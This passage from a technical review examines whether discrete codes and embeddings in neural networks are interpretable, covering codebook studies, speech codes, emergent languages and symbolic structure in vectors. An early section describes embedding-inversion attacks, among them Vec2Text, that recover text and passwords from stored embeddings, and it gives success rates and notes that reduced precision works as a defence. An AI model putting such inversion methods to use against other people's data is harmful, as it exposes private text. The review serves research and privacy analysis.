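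2. The embedding model converts the guess into a new embedding, ê.
3. A second language model receives e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected text.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to 50 times.

For 32-token passages, the first guess at the text from its embedding was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the passages exactly, and keeping several candidate texts in each round raised this to 92%. The embedding has ample room for such a passage, since 32 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 take about 480 bits and the embedding's 768 numbers hold 12,288 bits at 16 bits each.

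Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with the published models in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* and recovered 94%. Longer texts are much harder to recover. With embeddings from an OpenAI model, both teams recovered about 8% of passages of around 81 tokens. Seputis and colleagues also tried the same inversion model, which was trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, on shorter passages of 32 tokens, and it recovered only 4.8%.

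Inversion also depends on numerical precision that search doesn't need. Seputis and colleagues rounded each number in the embeddings to 8 bits. On a collection of arguments, this cut the overlap between recovered and original wording from 59.1 to 19.0 on a 100-point scale, while search quality stayed the same.

When inversion fails, the result can still look convincing, because a language model fills the gaps with plausible text. In one clinical note, Vec2Text changed the name "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson". Models trained to rebuild text make similar mistakes. The blog post *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* describes a test of Meta's SONAR, which stores a paragraph in 1,024 numbers. SONAR reproduced a paragraph about itself almost word for word, but where the original mentioned embedding in French and decoding in English, the copy mentioned decoding into French and encoding into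 English.

When a decoder recovers text from an embedding, it can be unclear how much of the text comes from the embedding and how much the decoder guessed. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied Vec2Text to a newer OpenAI model's embeddings of texts with 60 to 80 characters. They recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts but only 9.8% of code snippets. Many of the prompts may follow familiar patterns, such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a language model can complete on its own. Elaasar and Lopes didn't run the decoder without the embedding, so they can't separate the two contributions.

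Passwords are harder to guess from ordinary English, so recovering them is a better test of how much information comes from the embedding itself. Seputis and colleagues recovered 36% of easy passwords, such as "mafia4", and 4% of hard ones, some of which were random strings.

The methods that *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reviews all need either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. This limits attackers but not researchers studying their own models. But those researchers usually already have the original text, and recovering it doesn't show which numbers encode which words or which words affect a ranking. Like a probe, inversion shows that information is present without showing that the model uses it.

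### Discrete codes as a tool of analysis

Researchers can also make a dense retriever discrete to study it. In *Interpreting Dense Retrieval as Mixture of Topics*, Zhan, Mao and colleagues (2021) did this to avoid choosing a similarity threshold. They used product quantization, with up to 48 parts per embedding.

The encoders were trained together with the codebooks, so the analysed retriever had already adapted to the codes. It scored 0.335 on passage search, using the same kind of score as in the table above, while two ordinary dense retrievers scored 0.330 and 0.347. A version that applied k-means clustering to finished embeddings scored 0.285. Codes can therefore be added purely for analysis, but they describe the original model less faithfully.

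Passages with the same code often shared a topic, such as energy or art. One passage discussed a law that defines full-time work as 30 hours a week. One of its codes also appeared in passages about periods of time, and another in passages about pay.

Zhan and colleagues then tested whether different parts of the embedding depend on different words. For each part, they kept the 5% of words that most affected it, masked the rest, and measured how far the part moved from its code. With 48 parts, the average error was 1.26. It was 1.59 when they instead kept the words that most affected another, randomly chosen part, so the parts respond to somewhat different words. The topic names have less support, because they took them from selected examples and word clouds and didn't check whether the names predicted the codes of new passages.

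## Whether a single code has one stable meaning

A name for a code is useful only if it still applies when the code appears somewhere new. This depends on three properties. Consistency means that each code has one content, so all its occurrences share something a person can describe. Uniqueness means that no other code has that content, so searching for the code finds every occurrence of the content. Independence from context means that the content stays the same regardless of the surrounding codes.

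Precision and recall, two standard measures from search, can be used to measure a code's consistency and uniqueness, respectively. Suppose a codebook for photographs has a code that appears 100 times, 90 of them on dogs, in a collection that contains 300 dogs. Its precision for dogs is 90/100, or 90%, so it is fairly consistent. Its recall is 90/300, or 30%, so the other 210 dogs must have other codes. Neither figure measures the effect of context. If the ten exceptions are all wolves, and a code for snow appears next to this one in only those ten cases, then the code means "wolf" next to the snow code and "dog" elsewhere.

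Precision also has to be compared with a baseline. In a collection where 85% of the photographs show dogs, a code assigned at random would have a precision of about 85% for dogs. Precision depends on the content being measured too, so the same code might have a precision of 90% for dogs, 100% for animals and 20% for spaniels.

### A network with known states

The best result for codes comes from a small model that Tamkin and colleagues trained on the output of a machine with 100 states. Each state has a two-digit name and ten possible successors, all equally likely. The model reads one digit at a time, so the states 18, 00 and 39 arrive as 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9, and it must infer which digits belong together. Because the researchers know the machine's state at every step, they can measure exactly what each code responds to.

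In the last three feedforward blocks, some codes fire on the second digit of one particular state. Code 2543 in one of these blocks, for example, fires on the 0 of state 40. Other codes fire on a particular digit after a particular state, and there are 686 such combinations. A block outputs only 128 numbers, too few for each combination to have its own neuron.

Each state code was compared with the neuron that had the highest precision when every neuron's threshold was set to match the code's recall. The codes had an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons.

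This is good evidence that codes can be consistent, but the comparison favors them. The average covers only codes already identified as state codes, and Tamkin and colleagues could find no pattern in when some other codes fired. Single neurons are also a weak baseline, because superposition spreads each feature over many of them. A linear probe would be a stronger baseline, though unlike the codebook it needs the state labels.

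The model in this test was also poor at its task: only 64% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 97% for the same network without codebooks. A version with 128 active codes per codebook reached 96%, but it can spread one state over many codes.

Consistency fell in the later layers. The last feedforward block used only 247 codes in the evaluation, and it had to assign one code to each digit. Those digits occur in at least 786 situations, counting the second digit of each of the 100 states and the 686 combinations of a state and the digit after it. Each code therefore has to cover more than three situations on average.

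Situations that shared a code tended to lead to similar predictions about the next digit. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the network shifts in its later layers from identifying the state to forming its prediction. A shared code may therefore still have a single meaning, such as "the next digit is probably 3 or 7", but it would seem inconsistent to someone who checked it only against states.

### Codes chosen because they looked clear

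Ordinary text comes with no list of true states, so for their language models Tamkin and colleagues started from the codes instead. They picked codes that seemed to have a simple meaning, such as years beginning with 2, and wrote a regular expression for each, a pattern that a computer can match against text. They measured how often each code fired on a match, then searched the network for the most precise neuron at the same recall. The codes' average precision was over 30% higher than the neurons'.

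This shows that some codes mark a simple pattern much better than any neuron does, but not how common such codes are. If only 100 codes out of 10,000 marked a simple pattern, the procedure would produce the same result. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge a possible slight bias in favour of codes, and argue that searching every neuron reduces it. But the neurons are still tested on patterns that someone wrote to fit the codes. A fairer test would draw codes at random, or start from a list of patterns written before anyone had looked at the codes.

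A code can also have high precision but low recall. One code in the Wikipedia model fires on months after a preposition, as in "in August" or "on 7 December". It identifies that construction well, but someone using it to find every mention of a month would probably miss many.

Topics are spread across even more codes. Tamkin and colleagues found 18 codes for video games by looking for codes active on more than half the words of a passage, then checking them by hand. The 18 codes came from only four attention heads, each with its own codebook, so even a single codebook can hold several codes for the same topic. This may be hard to avoid when eight codes are active at once, because the network can use several of them together to represent a topic.

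A code may also fire on an unexpected word. In a language model trained on children's stories, Tamkin and colleagues describe a code for fighting that might fire on "the" but not on the adjacent word "quarrel". In one of their examples it fires on "quarrel loudly", but in another it fires on "the" in a sentence about a fight over a thread. They suspect that the network stores information at one word and uses attention to retrieve it at another.

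A reader who saw only a list of the words under this code, which include "the" and "over", might dismiss it as meaningless. The code looks quite consistent when each word is shown in its sentence. The amount of context shown therefore affects how consistent a code seems, and researchers should set that amount in advance because almost any two long passages have something in common.

### Codes in a game-playing agent

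Eaton and colleagues got a much less favourable result with IRIS, an agent that learns to play a game by building a model of it. An encoder turns each image of the screen into codes from a codebook of 512, a decoder rebuilds the image from them, and a transformer learns to predict how the codes change. They trained the agent on Crafter, an open-world survival game similar to Minecraft, then recorded 127,434 transitions from one moment to the next over 714 episodes.

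They measured the consistency of each code as follows:

1. Grad-CAM, a method that uses a network's gradients to score the importance of image regions, produced a heatmap for each use of a code, with the other codes masked.
2. They cropped the image to the regions with high scores.
3. ResNet50, a network trained to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection, turned each crop into a vector.
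4. They averaged the vectors for each code and calculated the mean cosine similarity between this average and the individual vectors.

Most codes scored barely higher than randomly chosen crops. A few captured something recognisable, such as stone, grass, water or the numbers in the player's inventory, but these also had exceptions. Of the ten highest-scoring codes with enough examples, only a few formed tight clusters, and some formed several separate ones.

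This result may partly reflect the measuring tools. Grad-CAM returned a heatmap of zeros in 90% of cases. Eaton and colleagues discarded these, leaving 205,231 heatmaps, or about 1.6 per image instead of about 16. Grad-CAM normally keeps only positive contributions, so an empty heatmap doesn't show that a code had no content. The consistency scores cover only the remaining tenth, which may not be typical.

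ResNet50 is also a doubtful measure of similarity here, because it was trained on photographs and Crafter's images are simple blocky drawings. It may give all of them similar vectors, which would make the scores close together. Suppose that 81% of each vector's squared length lies along one direction common to all Crafter images, and that the rest is unrelated from crop to crop. Random crops then score √0.81 = 0.90. If the crops for one code have half of the remaining 19% in common, that code scores √0.905 ≈ 0.95. A code with identical crops scores 1. On a plot, the code scoring 0.95 would look only slightly better than chance, although its crops have a good deal in common.

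However, the tools are unlikely to explain the whole result. Eaton and colleagues also printed crops for codes selected by frequency, and most of these crops look mixed to the eye. That evidence doesn't depend on ResNet50, though it does depend on Grad-CAM. The method also picked out water and grass, so it can detect a consistent code, at least for a texture that fills much of the screen. Small objects may be harder to detect, since a rectangular crop around a cow also contains grass.

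Crafter allows a more direct test because it draws its images from a grid of known materials and objects. A researcher could count how often each code coincides with each material or object, much as Tamkin and colleagues did with the states of their machine.

Eaton and colleagues also considered whether pairs of codes have clearer meanings than single codes. The crops for the two most frequent pairs were extremely consistent, but one of those pairs occurred only in a single episode, in which neighbouring images look alike anyway. Each pair appeared in only about 0.1% of images. Interpreting even a tenth of the agent's observations this way would require analysing a great many combinations, which Eaton and colleagues doubt is possible.

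The heatmaps for each code usually covered the same part of the screen, especially when the code was frequent. So a code may depend more on where something is than on what it is. Comparing cropped objects could not detect this kind of consistency.

### Codes that rely on their neighbours

The Z-tokens of Li and colleagues, which a language model writes as shorthand for a long text, fall somewhere between these results. To measure their consistency, Li and colleagues collected the text around each occurrence of a Z-token, turned it into a vector with a frozen model such as BERT, and averaged the similarity over all pairs of occurrences:

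C(z) = average over p < q of sim(F(cₚ), F(c_q)),

where cₚ is the text around occurrence p and F is the frozen model. The mean over Z-tokens was 0.75, with a spread of 0.11. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the model reuses Z-tokens in a regular way.

The paper gives no figure for chance, which makes 0.75 hard to interpret. Models like BERT often assign high similarities to unrelated passages, so 0.75 would be impressive if random pairs of passages scored 0.3 but would mean very little if they scored 0.7. This baseline would be easy to compute by randomly scattering the same number of occurrences of each Z-token over the same texts and recalculating C(z).

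A Z-token is unlikely to have a fixed meaning on its own because the vocabulary has only about 8,000 of them. At a nominal compression of four to one, each Z-token replaced an average of 5.1 ordinary tokens. English has far more than 8,000 phrases of that length, so the model has to use the same Z-token for many of them. The decompressor chooses among these phrases using the whole sequence of Z-tokens and the text it has already written.

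Dependence on context is therefore useful for compression. Similarly, you can't tell whose telephone number it is from the digit 4 alone. The decompressor always has the neighbouring Z-tokens, so its training doesn't penalise a code that is ambiguous by itself. That ambiguity is a problem for a person who looks up a single Z-token. The compressor can also write several valid sequences for the same input, so the encoding isn't unique.

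### Codebooks fitted to finished language models

Other researchers leave the language model unchanged and fit a codebook to its activations. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced CLVQ-VAE, which learns codes that link two layers. It assigns each word's activation at the lower layer to one code, and a decoder uses the codes to predict the activations at the higher layer. In the main version, the decoder can also use the lower layer's continuous vectors. This is meant to leave the codes free for high-level concepts, but it also means that a code needn't contain everything the decoder uses.

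One test measured label purity, the degree to which the words assigned to a code come from sentences with the same label, such as positive or negative. On film reviews and online comments, purity was between 0.60 and 0.76, where chance is 0.50. On news articles with four topics, it was between 0.35 and 0.47, where chance is 0.25. The codes therefore carry some information about the label, but a large share of a code's words come from sentences with a different label from the code's most common one.

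The same word can also receive different codes in different sentences. Depending on the setting, between 28% and 76% of words had different codes in sentences with different labels. "Entertainment", for instance, had code 137 for one label and code 73 for the other. This is a failure of uniqueness if the code is meant to represent the word "entertainment", but it may be exactly right if the code is meant to represent "entertainment mentioned with approval".

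Garg and colleagues also ran a small human study. For each of 19 sentences from film reviews, they found the word that mattered most to the model's prediction and made a word cloud from the training words that had the same code. Fourteen people saw only the word clouds and guessed whether the model had classified each sentence as positive or negative. Their guesses matched the model's prediction 78% of the time, compared with 54% for word clouds from a clustering method. Random guessing would give about 50%.

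The people agreed closely with one another, so their 266 answers carry little more information than 19 independent ones. If they had been right on 15 of the 19 sentences, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy would run from about 54% to 94%. The task was also easy, because people could have guessed correctly even if the code only grouped favourable words.

In a follow-up, *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) fitted 400 codes to the last layer of each of several language models. Word clouds of the most frequent words show recognisable groups, such as baseball players ("Jeter", "Ramirez") and English football clubs ("Everton", "Arsenal"). Three language models used as judges ranked the method (VQLC) against two clustering methods on 600 test inputs. VQLC had the best average rank in 8 of 12 combinations of model and task.

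Some of these wins were tiny. On news articles with the Qwen model, the three average ranks were 2.00, 2.05 and 2.07. With LLaMA, k-means won easily on the same articles, with an average rank of 1.19 against 2.08 for VQLC, although the judges agreed less there than anywhere else. More importantly, the judges usually saw no more than ten frequent words from a code, and rated how well they explained the model's prediction for one input. A code could rate well even if its less frequent words had nothing in common. To test consistency, the judges would have to see a random sample of the code's occurrences.

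Counts of how often codes occur are even weaker evidence that a code has one stable meaning. *MemCode* (2026), which describes a memory system that stores an AI agent's dialogues as codes, reports that ten of its 1,024 codes account for 39% of assignments. The average dialogue uses 21% of the codebook, and 61 codes appear in all ten dialogues tested. The paper presents these patterns as evidence that the codes form a "structured semantic topology" rather than a set of arbitrary tokens.

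But arbitrary codes could produce similar patterns. Suppose someone randomly assigned every English word to one of 1,024 codes. The codes for "the" and "of" would be very frequent and appear in every dialogue, while many others would appear only when a particular subject came up. The counts would look structured because word frequencies are uneven, even though each code stood for a random set of words. Usage counts can show whether training has left most of the codebook unused, which is a common problem, but they can't show what any code means.

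### Four scores for the same speech codes

Even when researchers know the content they are looking for, the choice of score can change the answer. Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language*, compared learned speech codes with phonemes, the basic sounds that distinguish one word from another. They used four measures:

- A diagnostic classifier, which is a probe, predicts the phoneme at each moment from the code.
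- Normalised mutual information is 2I/(H₁ + H₂), where I is the information that codes and phonemes give about each other, and H₁ and H₂ are their separate entropies.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether utterances with similar code sequences also have similar phoneme sequences. It measures the difference between two sequences by the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one.
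- The ABX test takes two recordings of the same three phonemes, such as "beg", and one recording that differs in a single phoneme, such as "bag". It counts how often the codes for the two matching recordings are closer.

These measures can give very different scores for the same codebook. Suppose there are 40 equally common phonemes and 25 speakers, and every speaker has a separate code for every phoneme, for a total of 1,000 codes. The classifier is always right, because each code belongs to only one phoneme. Normalised mutual information is 2 × 5.32/(9.97 + 5.32) ≈ 0.70, because splitting the phonemes raises the entropy of the codes. The ABX score with three different speakers is no better than chance, because their recordings share no codes. Classifier accuracy depends only on whether each code consistently represents the same phoneme, while the other two scores also fall when a phoneme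 has several codes.

Higy and colleagues found disagreements of this sort. They trained one model to rebuild audio and another to match spoken captions to images, with codebooks of 32 to 1,024 codes. For the image-matching model, the largest codebooks generally matched phonemes best when measured on whole utterances, but smaller ones did better on the ABX test. The table gives the correlation between ABX and RSA scores, with RSA calculated on either three-phoneme clips or whole utterances.

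| Model | RSA on clips | RSA on whole utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Matches captions to images | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Rebuilds audio | 0.92 | 0.93 |

One possible explanation was that the image-matching model had been trained on whole sentences and handled short clips poorly. To test this, Higy and colleagues ran it on whole utterances and then extracted the relevant codes. The correlation between ABX and whole-utterance RSA was still only 0.14, so the problem is comparing such short sequences. When the codebook is large, two short sequences rarely share a code, so nearly all the distances are at or close to their maximum.

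They also tested untrained networks with random weights as a baseline. On the ABX test, the largest codebook in the audio-rebuilding model did about as well as an untrained one. Across both models, the highest RSA correlation was around 0.3 and the highest normalised mutual information was slightly above 0.25, which they call "moderate at best". The codes are related to phonemes, but too weakly to be treated as a phonetic alphabet.

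### When a code keeps its meaning

Much of the difference between these results probably comes from what training required of each code. In the state machine, one code per block had to carry whatever the later layers needed from that block. Giving the same code to two states with different successors would have made the predictions worse, and the states that did share a code mostly had similar successors. In Crafter, as Eaton and colleagues point out, the model has to rebuild the whole image from a combination of codes. It doesn't need a separate code for each object, as long as the codes together produce the right image.

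How much of the input can affect a code also seems to matter. Each vector that IRIS quantizes depends on the entire image, so the code for one corner can change when another corner does. Higy and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the difference between their two speech models. The ABX and RSA scores agreed for the audio-rebuilding model, whose codes depend on a short stretch of sound, but not for the image-matching model, whose recurrent layers can bring in information from the whole utterance.

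The number of codes has to suit the number of concepts. With 50 codes, Garg and colleagues found that different concepts often had to share one. With 800 or more, much of the codebook went unused, and they warn that concepts may be split across several codes. They considered 400 a good balance. Enlarging a codebook can therefore improve consistency but reduce uniqueness, and researchers who report only precision will see only the improvement.

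In the state machine experiment, there were far more codes than states, the task depended on those states, and only one code per codebook was active. Crafter differed in several of these ways, so comparing the two can't show which condition matters most. To separate the conditions within Crafter, researchers could restrict each encoder output to one square of the game's grid, vary the codebook size, and check a random sample of codes against the game's own record of what each square contains.

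## What structure a sequence of codes shows

A sequence can be informative even if none of its codes has a stable meaning. A reader can still count how often each code occurs (frequency), see which codes follow which (order), check whether early codes matter more than later ones (hierarchy), and look for parts that recombine (composition). In a compositional sequence, the meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of the parts and their arrangement, as in "red triangle".

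All four can mislead. If someone cuts a network's vector space into 50 random regions and uses the region numbers as codes, the codes don't stand for anything in particular, but their sequences still have regularities because the inputs do.

| Structure | What would count as evidence | What random regions also produce |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Use of a code changes with a known property of the input, by more than it does with shuffled labels | Some codes are common and others rare |
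| Order | Shuffling the codes within a sequence removes information | Codes repeat, and some pairs are common |
| Hierarchy | Early codes match broad categories and later ones divide them | With nested regions, each code narrows down the position |
| Composition | Each part contributes the same content in combinations nobody has tested before | Similar inputs often share codes |

### Frequency

Uneven counts are weak evidence of structure, as the random word codes in the previous section illustrated. Training can also even out the counts. For example, the loss for Z-tokens, the learned shorthand of Li and colleagues, includes a term that pushes the model to use the whole vocabulary equally. Testing whether the frequencies change with the input is more informative.

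Liu did this to test whether V-JEPA 2, a video model trained to predict hidden parts of a clip, represents physical variables. The codebook assigned one of eight codes to each small patch of a clip, and the most common code represented the whole clip. Liu used pairs of actions as substitutes for the variables: archery and bowling for grip, kite flying and high jumping for the shape of the object, and marching and archery for timing.

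The same code was dominant in all five actions. It represented nearly every archery clip, about 90% of bowling clips and about 70% of marching clips. Liu concludes that the model represents different actions with a shared core and encodes their differences as small shifts, which were largest for timing. Liu acknowledges that eight codes may also be too few to separate the actions.

The reported p-values, about 0.0001 or lower, make these differences look more certain than they are. Liu warns that the tests treat patches from the same clip as independent, although there were only nine or ten clips per action. With ten clips each, bowling differs from archery by a single clip, and a single exception must fall in one action or the other. Marching has three exceptions and archery none, but three exceptions scattered at random over 20 clips would all land in the same action about 21% of the time.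 Liu didn't run a test with shuffled labels. The paired actions also differ in more than the intended variable, since archery took place outdoors and bowling indoors.

### How many codes a text receives

The length of a sequence can carry information too. The Z-token compressor determines how many codes to produce, so two texts of equal length can receive different numbers of codes. Li and colleagues took 10,000 segments of 256 ordinary tokens, half in the style of Wikipedia and half in that of HotpotQA, a question-answering data set. They compared each segment's number of Z-tokens with its surprisal, which is higher for text that is harder to predict. Surprisal here is the average of −log p, where p is the probability a language model gave to the token that came next.

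The correlation was 0.54 on Wikipedia and 0.49 on HotpotQA. The most predictable fifth of the segments received 37.1 Z-tokens on average, and the least predictable fifth received 59.8. The number of Z-tokens correlated less with the share of names and rare words (0.36 and 0.43).

Li and colleagues explain the pattern as the best use of a limited budget. Suppose segment i contains Hᵢ units of information that the preceding text doesn't supply, and that Kᵢ codes reduce its error to Hᵢ exp(−βKᵢ). Minimising the total error for a fixed total number of codes gives

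Kᵢ = (1/β) log(βHᵢ/λ),

where λ depends on the budget. Less predictable segments get more codes, though doubling Hᵢ adds only (log 2)/β of them. The actual training resembles this only loosely. Its length penalty is (K/N − 1/r)² for a text of N tokens and a target compression ratio r, which pulls every text towards the same ratio. The differences in length therefore presumably come from the reconstruction loss, which is harder to reduce for unpredictable text.

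The derivation does not depend on which codes the compressor picks or how it arranges them. If someone replaced every Z-token with a random one after compression, the lengths and both correlations would not change, even though the sequences would be gibberish. A ZIP file also tends to be larger when its text is hard to predict. The correlations are therefore evidence only about how many codes the compressor uses. Evidence of a grammar would have to concern the codes themselves, such as rules about which codes can follow which and how their order changes the meaning.

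### Order

Random regions can produce ordered sequences of codes because neighbouring moments of a recording sound alike. Their vectors often fall in the same region, so the code repeats. A sound that usually follows another also produces a common pair of codes.

Sarkar and Magimai-Doss (2025), in *Leveraging Sequential Structure in Animal Vocalizations*, tried to tell animal calls apart by the order of their sounds. In earlier work they had averaged the vectors of each call, which discards that order. They now passed four collections of calls through the speech model HuBERT and trained a codebook of 50 codes on its vectors, so that each call became a sequence of codes. They compared sequences by edit distance, the same length-adjusted count of changes that Higy and colleagues used for speech codes.

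With nearest-code quantization, calls of the same type by the same animal were closest on average, and calls of different types by different animals were farthest apart. So the sequences carry information about the calls, but that information may not be in the order of the codes. If one type of call used only codes 1 and 2 and another used only codes 3 and 4, the distance between their sequences would be at its maximum whatever the order.

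Sarkar and Magimai-Doss then classified each call by its nearest neighbours in edit distance. For comparison, they trained a linear classifier on the mean and standard deviation of each call's dense vectors, which discard the vectors' order. The table gives the percentage of calls assigned to the right type, averaged over types.

| Data set | Chance | Code sequences | Averaged dense vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
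| Bosshard | 14.3 | 35.2 | 48.8 |
| Wierucka | 8.3 | 54.9 | 74.4 |
| Abzaliev | 7.1 | 25.2 | 41.1 |
| IMV | 9.1 | 40.7 | 61.8 |

The dense averages also identified the caller more accurately, scoring 59.1% against 17.4% for the code sequences, with 80 callers to choose from. Sarkar and Magimai-Doss conclude that quantization lost more information than the order added. But the classifiers also differed. A linear classifier learns which coordinates matter, while edit distance treats any two different codes as equally unlike, even if their vectors are almost the same. Sarkar and Magimai-Doss report no test with shuffled sequences, so it is unclear how much the order contributed.

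### Hierarchy

Residual codes run from coarse to fine by construction, like the digits of a house number. In 347, the 3 gives a rough position on the street and the 7 an exact one, but the houses from 300 to 399 may have nothing else in common. Coarse-to-fine order therefore doesn't guarantee a hierarchy of meaning, in which inputs with the same first code would belong to one broad category, such as animals, and the second code would divide it into narrower ones, such as dogs and birds.

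Random nested regions would also show some of this hierarchy, because similar inputs tend to have similar vectors. A fair test would therefore check whether the trained codes match a known classification better than random nested regions of the same sizes. Search systems that identify each item by a sequence of codes rely on this hierarchy when they treat a shared prefix as a sign of similarity.

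Liu plans to add residual codes to the video codebook to see whether the five actions separate within their shared cluster. Liu expects timing to remain the strongest contrast if the cluster reflects how the model represents actions and not just the codebook's small size.

### Measuring composition

Much of the evidence on composition comes from emergent languages, which are codes that neural networks invent to solve a task together. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which a sender sees an object with two to four attributes, such as colour and shape, and writes a fixed-length message. A receiver has to name every attribute from the message alone. Training leaves out a tenth of the combinations, so the networks might see blue triangles and red circles in training but blue circles only in the test.

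Chaabouni and colleagues used three measures of composition:

- Topographic similarity is the correlation, over all pairs of objects, between how much the objects differ and how much their messages differ.
- Positional disentanglement is high if each position in the message carries information about only one attribute. It is the average over positions of (I₁ − I₂)/H, where I₁ and I₂ are the information that the position gives about its best and second-best attribute, and H is the position's entropy.
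- Bag-of-symbols disentanglement uses the same formula but replaces the positions with counts of how often each symbol occurs.

The two binary codes for coloured shapes from earlier in the report show how the measures differ. The first digit gives the shape in both, so the table lists each code by its second digit.

| Second digit | Topographic similarity | Positional | Bag-of-symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
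| Colour | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 for red squares and blue circles | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The readable code gets the lowest possible bag-of-symbols score, because a 1 could refer to either the shape or the colour. A low score may therefore only mean that a code composes its parts in another way. High topographic similarity isn't conclusive either, since random regions can also give similar inputs similar codes.

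Synonyms also lower the scores. Suppose one position has two symbols for red and two for blue, and the sender picks between synonyms at random. Every symbol has one meaning, but the position has 2 bits of entropy and gives only 1 bit about colour, so it scores 0.5. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) argues that variation of this general kind has kept many of the usual measures from detecting composition in emergent languages.

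### Composition and generalization

Chaabouni and colleagues found that networks don't need a compositional code to describe new combinations. Their networks handled new combinations almost perfectly once the number of possible objects was large enough. They also tested 141 settings for a correlation between compositionality and accuracy on new combinations, using three measures of compositionality in each. Only four settings showed a significant correlation (p < 0.01) on at least one measure, about as many as chance would produce. But most settings had at most ten runs, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

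In one setting, positional disentanglement ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 among codes with over 98% accuracy on new combinations. But 90% of all codes that scored above 0.5 on this measure were more than 80% accurate on new combinations. Here too, composition by position seems helpful but not necessary for generalization.

Chaabouni and colleagues analyzed one code that was over 99% accurate. Its three-symbol messages described objects with two attributes of 100 values each. They kept the symbols in one position, shuffled those in the other positions across messages, and checked what the receiver could still decode.

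| Position kept | Attribute 1 correct | Attribute 2 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | 1% | 68% |
| 3 | 89% | 1% |

The receiver got attribute 1 entirely right from positions 1 and 3 together, and attribute 2 entirely right from positions 1 and 2, although position 1 looks useless on its own. The first symbol resolves whatever the others leave ambiguous. Someone compiling a dictionary for this code would do fairly well with positions 2 and 3, but might wrongly dismiss position 1 as noise.

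Compositional codes were also easier for new networks to learn. When Chaabouni and colleagues froze the senders and trained new receivers, the correlation between positional disentanglement and learning speed was 0.87 for receivers of the original design and 0.35 for receivers of a quite different design. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) disputes the link with speed. *Information Structure in Mappings* might reconcile the findings on generalization. It reports that regularity correlates strongly with generalization early in training, but that the correlation disappears once the code is regular enough to generalize reliably.

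Newer work has produced compositional codes much more reliably. Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, had networks describe simulated videos of a ball that slides down a ramp and bounces. Each sender wrote two symbols from a vocabulary of five. The receiver had to decide which of two balls was more elastic and which had more friction, neither of which is visible in a single frame. With two senders, 54% of 80 runs produced a code whose positions specialised in different properties. Accuracy on new combinations was 79.3% in these runs and 75.9% in the others. With four senders, each watching some of the frames, all 80 runs produced such a code, and accuracy rose to 98.3%.

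Kaszyński's disentanglement score divides by I₁ instead of H, so it can't be compared directly with the one above. A position that carried only a trace of information about friction, and none about elasticity, would get a perfect score of 1. But blanking one position lowered accuracy by about 15% on the property it encoded and by less than 3% on the other. This is good evidence that the receiver uses the positions separately.

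Two features of the training probably encouraged this. Kaszyński replaced the receivers with untrained ones every 40 epochs, which favours codes that are easy to learn. Without these replacements, only 20% of runs produced a compositional code. The receiver also gave separate answers about elasticity and friction, so the task distinguished the two factors, unlike a reconstruction loss. The method failed on ordinary visual categories, where the networks memorised a code for each class.

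Image codes can also represent separate factors if the system is designed to separate them. Neural Language of Thought Models, a system by Wu and colleagues that Liu describes, quantizes an image factor by factor and so learns codes for independent properties. To check what a code controls, a researcher changes it and compares the decoded images. Changing almost any code will alter the image, so the important test is whether it alters the same property whatever the other codes are. Liu notes that the system relies on training designed to produce such codes, so its success doesn't show that ordinary codebooks have them.

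### Symbolic structure in dense vectors

If composition depends more on training than on a codebook, dense vectors might have it too. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this by describing vectors in terms of fillers and roles. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers are the three words, and their roles are subject, verb and object. Adding up one vector per word would lose the roles, because "dogs chase cats" would give the same sum.

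A tensor product representation avoids this by multiplying each filler vector f by a role vector r before adding. For a simple case, let cats be the number 1 and dogs the number 2, leave out the verb, and let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). "Cats chase dogs" becomes

1 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1) = (3, −1),

and "dogs chase cats" becomes (3, 1). Neither coordinate names the subject, but half their sum does: it is 1 in the first sentence and 2 in the second. Half the difference, first minus second, gives the object. Vectors that look unreadable number by number can therefore have an exact symbolic structure.

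McCoy and colleagues look for this structure in a trained network as follows:

1. They choose a set of roles, such as a letter's position counted from both ends of a list, and break each input into filler and role pairs.
2. They learn filler vectors, role vectors, a matrix W and an offset b so that W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b comes as close as possible to the network's own vector, where ⊗ multiplies every number in f by every number in r.
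3. They put this approximation in place of the network's vector and count how often the rest of the network still gives the right output.

On small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters, roles based on both ends of the list gave at least 97% accuracy on average for every combination of task and network design. Giving all letters the same role failed, as expected when order matters, but worked for networks that sorted letters alphabetically. A scheme with 729 roles based on each letter's neighbours did worse than the scheme with 21 roles based on position, so the method's flexibility doesn't explain its success.

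The approach also worked on GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors for the varying part of the input at every layer while it solved arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar problems. With roles suited to each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

They could also change the structure. To move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then behaved as if its input were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Over 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. Changing a word's role worked much less well when they edited only that word's vectors, so information about structure seems to be spread over several positions.

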